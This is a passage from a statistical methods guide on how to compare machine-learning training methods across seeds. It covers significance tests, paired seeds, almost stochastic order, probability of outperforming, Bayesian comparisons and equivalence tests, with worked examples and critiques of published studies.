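| Normal against a lognormal twice as wide | The tests of the mean also about 10%, even with many runs |

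These results support the usual advice to switch to a rank test for non-normal scores only if both methods' score distributions have the same shape. If the shapes differ, two methods can have the same median even though a run of one beats a run of the other more than half the time. The Mann-Whitney test is sensitive to this difference and more likely to detect it with more runs. Colas and colleagues count such detections as false positives because their null hypothesis is that the medians are equal.

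Welch's test and the pooled t-test withstood violations of their assumptions best, and Welch's false positive rate was always slightly lower. But both tests' false positive rates could reach about 10% when one distribution was skewed, whatever the number of runs, and a bimodal distribution raised them when there were fewer than ten runs.

Colas and colleagues then shifted one distribution to measure power. The table gives the percentage of simulated comparisons in which each test found the difference, for normal scores with equal spreads.

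| Standardized effect | Runs per method | Welch | Mann-Whitney | Permutation | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 69 | 68 | 69 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 94 | 93 | 94 | 95 |
| 1 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 25 | 41 |
| 1 | 5 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 46 |
| 1 | 10 | 55 | 51 | 56 | 65 |
| 1 | 20 | 86 | 86 | 87 | 89 |
| 2 | 3 | 37 | 0 | 59 | 80 |
| 2 | 5 | 77 | 68 | 79 | 91 |
| 2 | 10 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 99 |

The bootstrap appears to be the most powerful test with few runs, but a test that produces too many false positives will also detect more real differences. By 20 runs, the columns are nearly the same.

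An exact permutation test with three runs of each method can't reach the 5% level, yet the version used in the simulations found a difference in up to 59% of cases. With two runs, where the lowest exact p-value is 0.33, it found an effect of 2 in 79% of cases. The code probably ignored relabellings that tie with the observed result, including the original labelling. The advice from Colas and colleagues to avoid permutation tests below ten runs therefore applies to their implementation. A version that counts ties keeps its false positive rate at or below 5% for any number of runs when the two distributions are identical.

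For other shapes, the choice between a rank test and a test of means can matter more than the number of runs. With two equally wide lognormal distributions, ten runs each and an effect of 1, the Mann-Whitney test had 77% power and Welch's test had 65%. When one distribution was lognormal and the other bimodal, and one was twice as wide as the other, the Mann-Whitney test had 9% power and Welch's test had 94% with 100 runs and an effect of 0.5. A researcher would need to know the shapes to choose the better test, but five runs are too few to show them.

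### Where their text and tables disagree

Colas and colleagues give inconsistent run counts for an effect of 2. In their results section they write that 80% power takes a bit more than 10 runs, but in their discussion they recommend 5 to 10. Their table supports the lower range, since Welch's test has 77% power with 5 runs and 99% with 10. Their two run counts for an effect of 0.5, "more than 50" and about 100, are both compatible with the table.

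A more serious problem is that the table comparing SAC with TD3 seems to have its first four columns under the wrong headings. It lists a power of 11% for the Mann-Whitney test with two runs, which is impossible at the 5% level, and zero power for the t-test with two or three runs. In every other table, the zeros are in the columns for the rank tests. The text relies on this table when it says how many runs are needed to detect SAC's advantage, which was 0.93 standard deviations in the mean and 0.80 in the median. It gives 10 to 15 runs for tests of the mean and 15 to 20 for tests of the median.

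If the t-test and rank-test columns are swapped, the conclusion reverses, and tests of the mean need 15 to 20 runs while rank tests need 10 to 15. The bootstrap and permutation columns support this reading, because both tests compare means and have about 80% power with 15 runs and about 85% with 20. The standard formula also supports it, giving about 19 runs for an effect of 0.93.

According to the text, Welch's test with five runs would need three to four times the observed effect to reach 80% power. But in the simulations with SAC and TD3 scores, an effect of 2 gave 75% power, so a little more than twice the observed effect should be enough.

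Their main recommendation is still Welch's test, at the 1% level when the distributions are in doubt. They raised the minimum for the bootstrap to 50 runs, from the 20 that Colas and colleagues set in 2018. By the calculation above, the bootstrap's false positive rate is about 6.4% with 20 normally distributed runs of each method and 5.5% with 50, so the two minimums reflect different tolerances for a small excess over 5%.

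They also warn that t-tests with fewer than five runs usually give too many false positives, but that depends on the distribution. With normal scores and three runs, the main problem is low power. Welch's test detected a real effect of 0.5 in only 4.6% of cases, so its false positive rate can't have been much above 5%.

### Pairing runs by seed

A researcher can give both methods the same seeds and analyse the difference within each pair. If the two methods' scores have correlation ρ across seeds, the variance of the mean difference over n pairs is

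(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)/n.

Unequal spreads limit how much pairing can help. With standard deviations of 5.4 and 1.6, even a perfect correlation would remove only 54% of the variance, because B varies too little to cancel most of A's variation.

A paired t-test has a higher cut-off than an unpaired one. When two methods have equal spreads, pairing therefore shortens the confidence interval only if the correlation between paired runs exceeds about 0.58 with three pairs, 0.31 with five and 0.14 with ten. With only a few pairs, a weak correlation makes the interval longer than it would be without pairing.

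In the running example, the result of a paired t-test depends heavily on which runs share a seed. Suppose the ten scores came from five shared seeds, and A's runs and B's runs ranked the seeds in the same order, from worst to best. The differences would be −1, 7, 7, 8 and 9, and the test would give p = 0.028. If B's runs ranked the seeds in the opposite order, the p-value would be 0.12, even though the scores and means would be the same. Sorting unpaired scores and then subtracting them row by row would therefore produce an unjustified significant result.

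In the December 2025 study of a simulated economy, Sharma found correlations between paired runs that were high enough to change conclusions. When the government was trained to both raise output and reduce inequality, a basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by an estimated 0.039. The paired 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027, but treating the same 44 runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. An unpaired experiment would have needed about 21 times as many runs for the same precision.

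Sharma warns that the gain from pairing may disappear if the seed controls different random processes in the two programs, and that a negative correlation makes pairing worse than independent runs.

Comparisons often use three paired seeds, which are too few for an exact test to reach significance. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) compares training methods that share starting weights and data order, with three seeds in each of eight settings. It reports paired t intervals, which have a cut-off of 4.30 at two degrees of freedom, and an exact sign test, which it notes can't give a p-value below 0.25.

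*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes training the baseline and the new method with the same three seeds and accepting an improvement only if a BCa bootstrap interval lies above zero and a sign-flip permutation test gives p < 0.05. A sign-flip test reverses the signs of the paired differences in every combination and counts how often the resulting mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. Three differences have only eight sign combinations, so the exact p-value can't fall below 0.25 and the protocol can't accept any improvement. Du tested it on six modifications intended to give small real gains, and it accepted none of them.

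Du presents this as a deliberate guard against exaggerated claims and describes unpaired t-tests as optimistic. Welch's test gave p = 0.03 and p = 0.003 for two changes to a text classifier, with average gains of 0.64 and 1.03 points. But Du had chosen those changes to produce gains of about that size, so the t-tests may have been right. The control experiment can't show whether they were, because it ran identical code with identical seeds, so the differences were exactly zero and a false positive was impossible.

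A rule that rejects every result with three seeds provides no information about any particular one. Du expects the protocol to detect moderate effects with five or more seeds, but the lowest possible exact p-value with five pairs is 0.063, and at least six pairs are needed to get below 0.05.

The bootstrap half of the protocol has a different weakness, which is that a BCa interval can't extend beyond the lowest and highest observed differences. If the differences are distributed symmetrically, all three will fall on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time, so a nominal 95% interval can cover the true mean at most 75% of the time.

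Sign-flip tests have their own assumption, which is stronger than equal means. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which uses these tests on up to 32 shared seeds, states that the two scores in a pair must be interchangeable under the null hypothesis or their differences must be symmetric around zero. A method that usually gains a little and occasionally fails badly would violate this condition even if its average gain were zero.

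### Why a shared seed may mean little

Sharing a seed helps only if the same random choices push both methods' scores in the same direction. They often don't, because, as Jordan found, a tiny change to one starting weight can affect a run almost as much as a new seed. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found the same with the smallest change the computer could store. In one pair of otherwise identical runs, accuracy after three epochs was 41% and 31%, although both models finished near 90%.

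Their larger experiment is relevant to pairing. They trained 100 models with the same starting weights but different data orders, and another 100 with every source of randomness varied. If good starting weights led to good final scores, fixing them would noticeably reduce the spread. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.25 points with fixed starting weights and 0.26 with everything varied. Two models with the same starting weights disagreed on 10.6% of test images, and two that shared no source of randomness disagreed on 10.7%. So sharing starting weights barely made the scores more alike, even within a single method.

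Two different methods run with the same seed have even less in common. A robustness technique that changes the training images or the loss alters the weights from the first update, and this kind of instability can then erase the effect of a shared start. Different architectures don't even share starting weights. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, and a larger network uses more of them for its weights. Unless the program keeps separate sequences for separate purposes, every later random choice, such as the data order, then uses different numbers too.

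Simulation researchers have the same problem. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) compares simulations of births and maternal deaths with and without a preventive treatment. Sharing a seed through one central random number generator produced some correlation between the two versions, but matching each random number to the same event in both produced more. The correlation was also higher when the treatment reached 10% of people rather than 90%, because the two simulations then had more in common.

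This helps explain why Knopov and Shvai found no benefit for image classifiers trained from scratch, but a positive correlation for language models that shared a pretraining run. Shared seeds still make a comparison easier to reproduce, and they don't require a paired test. Welch's test is the safer default when the methods have different architectures or train from scratch. The researcher should choose between the paired and unpaired analysis before seeing the scores, using a correlation from earlier runs if one is available. This is because running both and reporting the smaller p-value raises the false positive rate.

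## What does almost stochastic order test?

In the running example, method A has the higher mean but also the lowest of the ten scores. A test of the mean averages that bad run with the four good ones. Someone who plans to train a method once and use whatever model comes out may care more about how bad a run can be. Almost stochastic order (ASO) compares the two score distributions from their worst runs to their best.

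### From stochastic order to a violation ratio

A method's quantile function Q(t) gives the score that a share t of its runs do not exceed. Q(0.5) is the median, and about 90% of runs score above Q(0.1). Method A stochastically dominates method B if

Q_A(t) ≥ Q_B(t) for every t between 0 and 1.

A's scores are then at least as high as B's at every quantile, from the worst runs to the best. *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* (Müller and Wiesel, 2026) explains that anyone who prefers higher scores should choose A in this case, however heavily they weigh bad runs.

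This condition is usually too strict, and data cannot establish it. Del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2017) note in *An optimal transportation approach for assessing almost stochastic order* that, without further assumptions, the most powerful 5% test of dominance ignores the data and declares dominance at random 5% of the time. Even a tiny violation among the worst runs would break the order, and no finite sample can rule one out.

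Del Barrio and colleagues therefore measure how badly the order is violated. Their violation ratio for the claim that A is better than B is

ε = ∫ over t where Q_A < Q_B of (Q_A(t) − Q_B(t))² dt / ∫ over all t of (Q_A(t) − Q_B(t))² dt.

The denominator is the squared Wasserstein distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The numerator is the part of it that contradicts the claim. The ratio is 0 if A dominates B and 1 if B dominates A.

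When A and B have equal numbers of runs, we can calculate ε by sorting each method's scores and pairing them by rank, worst with worst. Sorting is valid here, unlike in a paired t-test, because the ratio compares quantiles. In the running example, the differences are −1, 7, 7, 8 and 9, and their squares add up to 244. Only the −1 contradicts the claim that A is better, so ε = 1/244 ≈ 0.004.

Squaring makes large gaps count for much more than small ones. Without it, the violation would be 1 point against 31 points in A's favour. A theorem by Müller and Wiesel lets us interpret the unsquared version directly. If the ten scores were the whole distributions, A would be the better choice for anyone who values an extra point at one score at most 31 times as much as an extra point at another.

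Because of the squaring, the ratio can also favour the method with the lower mean. Suppose A's worst run had scored 42 instead of 57. A's mean would be 63, still three points above B's, but the ratio would be 256/499 = 0.51, slightly in B's favour. For two normal distributions, the ratio is below 0.5 only when A has the higher mean, but a method that occasionally fails badly doesn't have normally distributed scores.

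*Deep Dominance* (Dror, Shlomov and Reichart, 2019), which brought ASO to neural networks, shows the same reversal. It compared two versions of a network that finds names in text, one trained with a form of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and one without. The version with dropout had the higher mean (0.885 against 0.877), median and maximum, but its worst run scored 0.01, against 0.55 for the other version. ASO ranked the version without dropout higher. That may be the right choice for someone who fears a failed run, but it would be wrong as a claim about which version has the higher mean.

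The squared ratio also can't reliably rank several methods. Müller and Wiesel construct three score distributions in which the second beats the first with a ratio of 1/11, and the third beats the second with the same ratio. But the third has a ratio of 1/6 against the first, so at a cut-off of 0.1 it doesn't count as better. The unsquared version avoids this problem.

### The upper bound and the threshold

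The ratio of 0.004 describes ten observed scores, and new runs would give a different value. ASO therefore uses an upper confidence bound on the ratio, called ε_min:

ε_min = ε + 1.645 × s.

Here s is the standard deviation of the ratio over bootstrap resamples, and 1.645 is the normal cut-off for 95% one-sided confidence. The researcher declares A better if ε_min is below a threshold τ. Dror and colleagues use τ = 0.5, which requires only that less than half of the squared distance contradicts the claim.

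In the running example, the ratio in a resample depends mainly on how many times the resample includes A's 57.

| Copies of 57 | Share of resamples | Approximate average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0 |
| 1 | 41% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1 |

The standard deviation is about 0.064, so ε_min is about 0.11. A is therefore better under ASO at both τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.2, which agrees with the pooled t-test and the percentile bootstrap but not with Welch's test. But the bound is largely an extrapolation from one run, because about three quarters of the variance behind it comes from the 6% of resamples that contain the 57 three or more times.

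### Why a tiny ratio can go with a p-value above 0.05

Welch's test compares the gap between the means with the noise in the scores. The violation ratio compares one part of the gap with the whole gap, so the size of the gap cancels out. If every run of A had scored exactly 0.1 points more than the corresponding run of B (58.1, 59.1 and so on), the ratio would be 0, its best possible value, but Welch's test would give p = 0.92.

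Small ratios are also common when two methods are identical. If both have the same continuous distribution and five runs each, the number of sorted pairs that A wins is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 5. A therefore has a one in six chance of winning all five, which makes the ratio exactly 0, and a one in three chance of winning at least four, as in the running example.

The upper bound is supposed to allow for this, but the theory behind it doesn't cover the case. Del Barrio and colleagues prove that the estimated ratio is approximately normal when samples are large, the two distributions differ, and scores lie in a bounded range without gaps. If the methods are identical, the true ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. The variance in their theorem grows without limit as the two distributions approach each other, so the approximation is worst when seed noise is most likely to explain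 a gain. Scores that fall into separate clusters would violate the no-gaps condition.

### Error rates in simulations

Del Barrio and colleagues tested their method with 100 to 5,000 observations per group, and even 100 could be too few. In one case with normally distributed scores, the true ratio and the threshold were both 0.01, so the test should have declared almost stochastic order about 5% of the time. It did so 18% of the time with 100 observations per group and 8% with 5,000. In another case, the true ratio was 0.01, the threshold was 0.05, and one distribution was 1.5 times as wide as the other. The test correctly declared almost stochastic order 32% of the time with 100 observations and 93% with 1,000.

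In *deep-significance* (2022), Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen introduced a software package for ASO and other tests. They ran simulations with the sample sizes that machine learning researchers use. To measure false positives, they drew both groups from the same normal distribution. To measure missed differences, they raised one group's mean by a third of a standard deviation. The table gives both rates in percent, with a one-sided t-test at the 5% level for comparison.

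| Runs per method | False positives: ASO, τ = 0.2 | ASO, τ = 0.5 | t-test | Missed differences: ASO, τ = 0.2 | ASO, τ = 0.5 | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0 | 21.6 | 4.8 | 87.0 | 65.0 | 88.3 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 20.4 | 5.5 | 86.8 | 60.4 | 83.6 |
| 15 | 4.2 | 19.0 | 5.9 | 84.0 | 48.6 | 76.9 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 17.0 | 4.6 | 84.8 | 44.4 | 73.2 |

A threshold of τ = 0.5 is too lenient. When methods A and B are identical, ASO with five runs wrongly identifies A as better 22% of the time. By symmetry, it identifies B as better equally often, so about 43% of comparisons between identical methods give a false positive in one direction or the other. Ulmer and colleagues recommend τ = 0.2, which brings the false positive rate near 5%, although with five runs the rate was 8.8% for a distribution with heavier tails and 7.6% for a skewed one.

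At the stricter threshold of τ = 0.2, going from 5 to 20 runs lowers the share of differences that ASO misses by only two points, compared with 15 points for the t-test. The looser threshold of τ = 0.5 appears more powerful than the t-test only because it allows more false positives. A t-test at the 20% level has about the same false positive rate as ASO at τ = 0.5, and with 20 runs it misses 41% of differences, while ASO misses 44%. ASO therefore offers no gain in power on normally distributed scores, where the t-test performs best.

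Ulmer and colleagues also simulated scores from a mixture of two normal distributions, where ASO had almost no false positives at τ = 0.2. This result is hard to interpret because the t-test's false positive rate in the same simulation was 0.6% with 20 runs, while independent draws from such a mixture should give about 5%. The simulated scores may not match the paper's description.

Dror and colleagues had earlier reported low error rates at a threshold of 0.4, but their experiments don't show how ASO behaves with few runs. To measure false positives, they compared each of 255 sets of scores with a slightly noisy copy of itself. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, while the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.06, so the copies differed from the originals far less than two independent sets of runs of one method would differ from each other. They also split each set randomly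 into halves and found an average ratio of 0.5. Swapping the halves turns a ratio of ε into 1 − ε, so the average would be 0.5 even if every comparison gave a ratio of 0 or 1.

### Three to five runs

With very few runs, the bootstrap estimate of uncertainty can be zero. If every run of A scores higher than every run of B, the same is true in every resample, so the ratio is always 0, and its standard deviation and ε_min are also 0. This happens even if A scored 60.1, 60.2 and 60.3 and B scored 59.8, 59.9 and 60.0.

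With few runs, every run of A can beat every run of B by chance. If the methods are identical, the probability of this is 1 in 252 with five runs each, 1 in 20 with three and 1 in 6 with two. ASO's false positive rate is therefore at least 5% with three runs and at least 17% with two, whatever the value of τ. Samples that overlap slightly can also produce false positives, which raises these rates further.

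With five runs, complete separation is rarely the problem, but a single run can still determine the result. If A's worst run had scored 63, all of A's scores would have been above B's and ε_min would have been 0. If it had scored 50, the ratio alone would have been 0.21, and A would no longer have counted as better under ASO at τ = 0.2. Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge that several steps of the procedure hold only for infinitely large samples and suggest better estimates for small samples as future work.

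With five runs, researchers can reasonably report the ASO ratio alongside the scores, as a description of them. They need more runs or another test for evidence that A is better than B.

### How people misread ε_min

The most common mistake is to treat ε_min as a measure of confidence. Dror and colleagues call the value that ASO returns a confidence score, which they say should reflect the probability that the better model will produce a better output. The online documentation of deep-significance also says users can interpret it as a confidence score, though it adds that ASO doesn't compute p-values. The package's PyPI page says that a lower ε_min means a more confident result.

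If the bound is accurate, a lower ε_min means that the data are compatible only with smaller violations. The confidence level is the same whether ε_min is 0.01 or 0.4, because the researcher fixes it in advance, usually at 95%. An ε_min of 0.11 doesn't mean that A has an 11% chance of being worse, or that A loses 11% of comparisons. In the running example, A loses 20% of pairings with B, but the violation ratio is 0.4%.

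ASO may not find a winner, because ε_min can exceed 0.5 both for "A is better than B" and for "B is better than A". Dror and colleagues state that the two values add up to one, so that one of them must be below 0.5 except in an exact tie. The violation ratios do add up to one, but each ε_min adds a margin for uncertainty, so the two bounds add up to more than one. In the running example they are about 0.11 and 1.10 before software caps the second at 1.

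Dror and colleagues reanalyzed 510 comparisons between networks and cite as a strength that ASO found one network better in every comparison. A rule requiring a higher mean and a smaller standard deviation found a better network in 49% of cases, and the Mann-Whitney test in 1%. Nobody knows how many of the 510 pairs differed, so a high rate of decisions is not evidence of a good test. In many of the comparisons, the runs also differed in settings as well as seeds, so their spread was not due to seeds alone.

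Even the worked example by Ulmer and colleagues is inconsistent. They train a reinforcement-learning agent to balance a pole and compare two values of one setting, 10 and 20, with ten runs of each. ASO gives ε_min = 0.02 in favour of 10. In a later table that adds a third configuration, ε_min is 1.0 both for 10 against 20 and for 20 against 10, so the test favours neither. They still conclude from this table that 10 performed best.

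### The chance that one run beats another

A simpler way to compare the distributions is to measure how often a run of A scores higher than a run of B, which is 80% of the time in the running example. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, call this the probability of outperforming. It is the single-task version of the probability of improvement that Agarwal and colleagues used for Atari games.

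Bouthillier and colleagues recommend calling A better only if the probability that a run of A beats a run of B is at least 0.75. They chose this threshold because it separated published improvements from noise in their five case studies. For normally distributed scores with equal variances, 0.75 corresponds to a standardized effect of 0.95. To estimate the probability, the researcher pairs each run of A with one run of B, calculates the share of pairs that A wins, and computes a 95% percentile bootstrap interval for that share.

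- If the lower end is at or below 0.5, noise could explain the result and the researcher draws no conclusion.
- If the upper end is at or below 0.75, the difference is too small to matter.
- If the lower end is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75, A is better.

The last rule is weaker than it sounds, because the data only have to be compatible with 0.75. An estimate of 0.65 with an interval from 0.52 to 0.78 would pass.

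The procedure is inconclusive for the running example. A's score of 57 is lower than every score from B, and A's other four scores are higher than every score from B, so A scores higher in four of five pairs however the researcher matches them. The resulting estimate of 0.80 exceeds 0.75, but the bootstrap interval runs from 0.4 to 1, so five pairs are too few to rule out 0.5.

Bouthillier and colleagues simulated 50 runs of each method, using variances from their case studies.

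| Decision rule | False positives | Missed differences |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each method | about 10% | about 75% |
| Difference between averages above a fixed threshold | below 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming | about 5% | about 30% |

The figures for the probability of outperforming hold even when researchers tune each method's settings only once, and they improve with retuning for every run. The comparison with averages is less informative because the rule for averages ignored the noise in the scores and required a difference of about 2σ. With 50 runs, Welch's test would detect an effect of 0.95 more than 99% of the time if the runs were unbiased. The simulation therefore shows that a fixed threshold for averages is a bad rule, but it gives no reason to prefer the probability of outperforming to Welch's test.

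Bouthillier and colleagues recommend 29 runs of each method, which should give 95% power to detect a 0.75 probability that A beats B. Detecting a probability of 0.6 would take about 180 runs by the same formula. But the formula is for the Mann-Whitney test, which uses all pairings between the two groups, while their procedure uses only matched pairs. With 29 independent pairs, A has to win at least 20 for a significant result, and the power is about 83%.

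### When to compare whole distributions

The choice depends on how the method will be used. If someone cares about average robustness over many runs, Welch's test is still the better tool. If they will train one model with each method and keep the better one, the probability of outperforming is how often they will keep the model from method A. This probability ignores the size of wins and losses.

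Stochastic order is useful for recommending a method to users with different attitudes to risk. A hospital may refuse any method that sometimes fails, while a company that trains ten models and keeps the best may not mind. If A is better than B at every quantile, both should choose A. A plot of the two quantile functions shows at which quantiles A is worse. ε_min does not show this, because the violation ratio treats a shortfall among the best runs the same as an equal shortfall among the worst.

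Setting a minimum acceptable score in advance and counting the runs below it is a more direct way to answer a question about failures. If the minimum were 58, one of A's five runs would fail and none of B's would. The 95% confidence interval for A's failure rate would run from under 1% to 72%, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on B's would be 45%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs fail, a researcher needs 59 runs with no failures.

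## What do Bayesian comparisons and equivalence tests add?

Readers of a robustness paper often want to know how likely it is that method A is better than method B, or whether the two are close enough to treat as equal. A significance test gives neither answer, because a p-value isn't the probability that the methods are equal, and a high p-value may only mean there were too few runs.

Bayesian comparisons give the probability that the first method is more robust, that the second is, and that the two are practically equivalent. Equivalence tests address only the last possibility, but they limit how often a researcher will wrongly conclude that two methods are equivalent. Both need an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that the researcher decides in advance is too small to matter.

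*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) urged machine learning researchers to replace significance tests with Bayesian ones. In one example, two simple classifiers differed by an average of 0.2 points on a data set about hepatitis. The p-value was 0.077 with 15 of the 100 available results and 0.048 with all of them, so extra data made a trivial difference significant. The paper argues that enough data will always produce a significant result, because no two methods have exactly the same accuracy. With five runs of each method, the more common problem is that tests miss differences that matter.

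### From ten scores to three probabilities

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution over δ, the true mean of A minus the true mean of B. The prior describes how plausible each value of δ is before anyone sees the data. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the data under each value, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior distribution.

Benavoli and colleagues designed their test for cross-validation. In ten-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits a data set into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set. Ten repetitions give 100 differences in accuracy between two methods. These differences are correlated because the training sets overlap. The test gives δ a posterior with the shape of a t distribution, centred on the average difference, with n − 1 degrees of freedom and a squared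 scale of

(1/n + ρ/(1 − ρ)) × s²,

where s is the standard deviation of the n differences and ρ is their correlation. No unbiased estimate of ρ exists, so Benavoli and colleagues set it to the share of the data in each test fold, which is 0.1. For n = 100 the bracket is then 0.121, so the 100 overlapping results are worth about as much as eight independent ones.

Runs that differ only in their seed are independent, so ρ = 0 and the bracketed term becomes 1/n. Keeping ρ = 0.1 for five paired runs would make the interval about 25% too wide.

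The running example needs another change, because its runs are unpaired and A's scores vary more than B's. Each method therefore gets its own mean and its own σ. The prior that Benavoli and colleagues use treats all means as equally plausible and all orders of magnitude of σ as equally plausible. If scores are normally distributed, each method's posterior is then

true mean = observed mean + (s/√n) × T,

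where T follows a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For A, s/√n is 5.39/√5 = 2.41, and for B it is 1.58/√5 = 0.71. Subtracting gives

δ = 6 + 2.41 T_A − 0.71 T_B,

with four degrees of freedom for each T. This is a Behrens–Fisher distribution. It has no simple formula, but a computer can draw T_A and T_B a million times and count how often δ falls in a given range.

The middle 95% of the posterior runs from −1.0 to 13.0 points, slightly wider than the interval from Welch's test (−0.6 to 12.6). The probability that A has the higher true mean is 96%.

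That 96% includes leads too small to matter. Benavoli and colleagues therefore mark out a region of practical equivalence, which is the range of differences within the margin, and report how much of the posterior lies inside it and on either side. With a margin of one point, the running example gives these probabilities:

- 94% that A is better by more than one point
- 4% that the methods are within one point of each other
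- 2% that B is better by more than one point.

These probabilities are about the two true means. They differ from the chance that a single run of A beats a single run of B, which is estimated at 80% from the ten scores.

Benavoli and colleagues suggest declaring a result when one of the three probabilities exceeds 95%, so the running example falls just short of a decision. They derive this threshold by assuming that a wrong decision is 20 times as bad as no decision, which makes deciding worthwhile only when the chance of being wrong is below 1 in 20. Someone who considers a mistake only ten times as bad would need 90%, and would choose A.

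*A new Bayesian two-sample t-test for effect size estimation under uncertainty* (2019) describes another common rule, which uses the 95% highest density interval, the shortest interval that contains 95% of the posterior. The researcher declares equivalence if the interval lies entirely inside the region of practical equivalence, and a difference if it lies entirely outside. In the running example, the interval overlaps the region but extends far beyond it, so this rule gives no decision either.

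### How much the prior matters with five runs

The 94% depends on assumptions that ten scores can't check. The table recalculates the three probabilities, in percent, under other reasonable assumptions.

| Assumptions | A better by more than 1 point | Within 1 point | B better by more than 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate σ for each method, standard prior | 94 | 4 | 2 |
| One σ shared by both methods, standard prior | 96 | 3 | 1 |
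| Separate σ, all values of σ equally plausible | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Separate σ, sceptical prior on δ | 81 | 14 | 6 |

(The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

A passes the 95% threshold when the two methods share one σ because B's steady scores then count as evidence about how much A varies, as in the pooled t-test. The third row gives more weight to large values of σ, which five runs can't rule out. The sceptical prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of three points. It suits someone who expects about two thirds of new robustness methods to change accuracy by less than three points in either direction.

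If each method had 20 runs with the same means and standard deviations, A's probability would be above 99% in all four rows. Benavoli and colleagues also found little sensitivity to extreme priors in a rank-based version of their test, where the probability that one classifier was practically better stayed between 0.89 and 0.90. But that analysis had 54 data sets, so it doesn't show that the prior would matter as little with five runs.

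Bayes factors depend on the prior even more. A Bayes factor is the number of times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. It equals the odds after seeing the data divided by the odds before. Under the sceptical prior, the data raise the probability of a difference larger than one point from 74% to 86%, a Bayes factor of a little over 2 against equivalence. With a prior standard deviation of 30 points instead of 3, the data lower that probability from about 97% to 96%, so the Bayes factor slightly favours equivalence. The same ten scores therefore count as evidence for or against equivalence, depending on how large a difference the researcher thought possible. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) shows how to compute Bayes factors from ordinary posterior draws, which makes them easier to calculate but no less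 dependent on the prior.

### What the margin contributes

Benavoli and colleagues compared every pair of five classifiers on 54 data sets, for a total of 540 comparisons. The table shows how they sorted the results of a significance test using their 95% rule with a margin of one point.

| Significance test | Practically different | Practically equivalent | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant (199 comparisons) | 142 | 6 | 51 |
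| Not significant (341 comparisons) | 0 | 74 | 267 |

They count 222 decisions for the Bayesian test and 199 for the significance test. But 42 of the 80 findings of equivalence come from one pair, a decision tree and a slightly modified version of it. The true differences are also unknown, so the larger number of decisions doesn't show that the Bayesian test is more accurate.

The table also compares a test that has a margin with one that doesn't, so it doesn't isolate what the Bayesian calculation adds. With the standard prior and paired data, the two posterior probabilities outside the region of practical equivalence equal two ordinary one-sided p-values. A frequentist test with the same margin would have found equivalence in at least the same 80 cases, so the gain in this experiment comes from the margin.

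### Two one-sided tests

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the frequentist version, which came from drug research, where companies need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. It reverses the usual null hypothesis. The researcher assumes that the methods differ by at least the margin m and tries to reject that assumption in both directions. With Welch's standard error, SE, the two statistics are

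t_lower = (observed difference + m)/SE and t_upper = (observed difference − m)/SE.

The researcher declares equivalence if t_lower is above the one-sided 5% cut-off and t_upper is below the negative of that cut-off. The larger of the two p-values is the p-value of the whole procedure. Running two tests requires no correction, because the true difference can't lie beyond both ends of the margin at once.

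Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, point out that a confidence interval gives the same decision. Two methods are equivalent at the 5% level exactly when the 90% interval for their difference lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests leaves 5% in its own tail.

In the running example, SE is 2.51 and the cut-off is 2.05. With a one-point margin, t_lower = 7/2.51 = 2.79 passes, but t_upper = 5/2.51 = 1.99 fails because it would have to be below −2.05. The p-value is 0.95, and the 90% interval runs from 0.9 to 11.1 points. Even if the two observed means had been identical, the interval would have extended 5.1 points either side of zero, so five runs with this much noise can't establish equivalence within one point, whatever their means.

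A significance test and an equivalence test together have four possible outcomes. Knopov and Shvai tested pairs of training methods matched by seed, and their results include all four. In the table, differences are in percentage points and the equivalence margin is one point.

| Comparison | Pairs | Difference (90% interval) | Different from zero? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two learning rates for BERT, small inference task (RTE) | 25 | 9.8 (7.4 to 12.3) | Yes | No |
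| The same learning rates, large inference task (MNLI) | 25 | 0.4 (0.3 to 0.5) | Yes | Yes |
| Two optimizers, small image classifier | 10 | 0.0 (−0.8 to 0.8) | No | Yes |
| Half or full pretraining for BERT, RTE | 5 | 4.0 (−1.3 to 9.4) | No | No |

Significance tests alone would not distinguish the last two rows. The image classifiers' accuracies are within a point of each other, but the results from the five pairs of BERT models are compatible with either a loss of one point or a gain of nine.

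### How many runs equivalence takes

The formula that Knopov and Shvai use follows from the interval rule. Suppose that the two methods have exactly the same true mean and that σ is known. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the observed difference, so it lies inside the margin only if the observed difference is within m − 1.645 × SE of zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, this distance must be at least 1.282 standard errors, because 80% of a normal distribution lies within 1.282 standard deviations of its mean. So m = (1.645 + 1.282) × SE. With SE = σ√(2/n), this gives

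n = 2(1.645 + 1.282)²σ²/m² ≈ 17.1(σ/m)².

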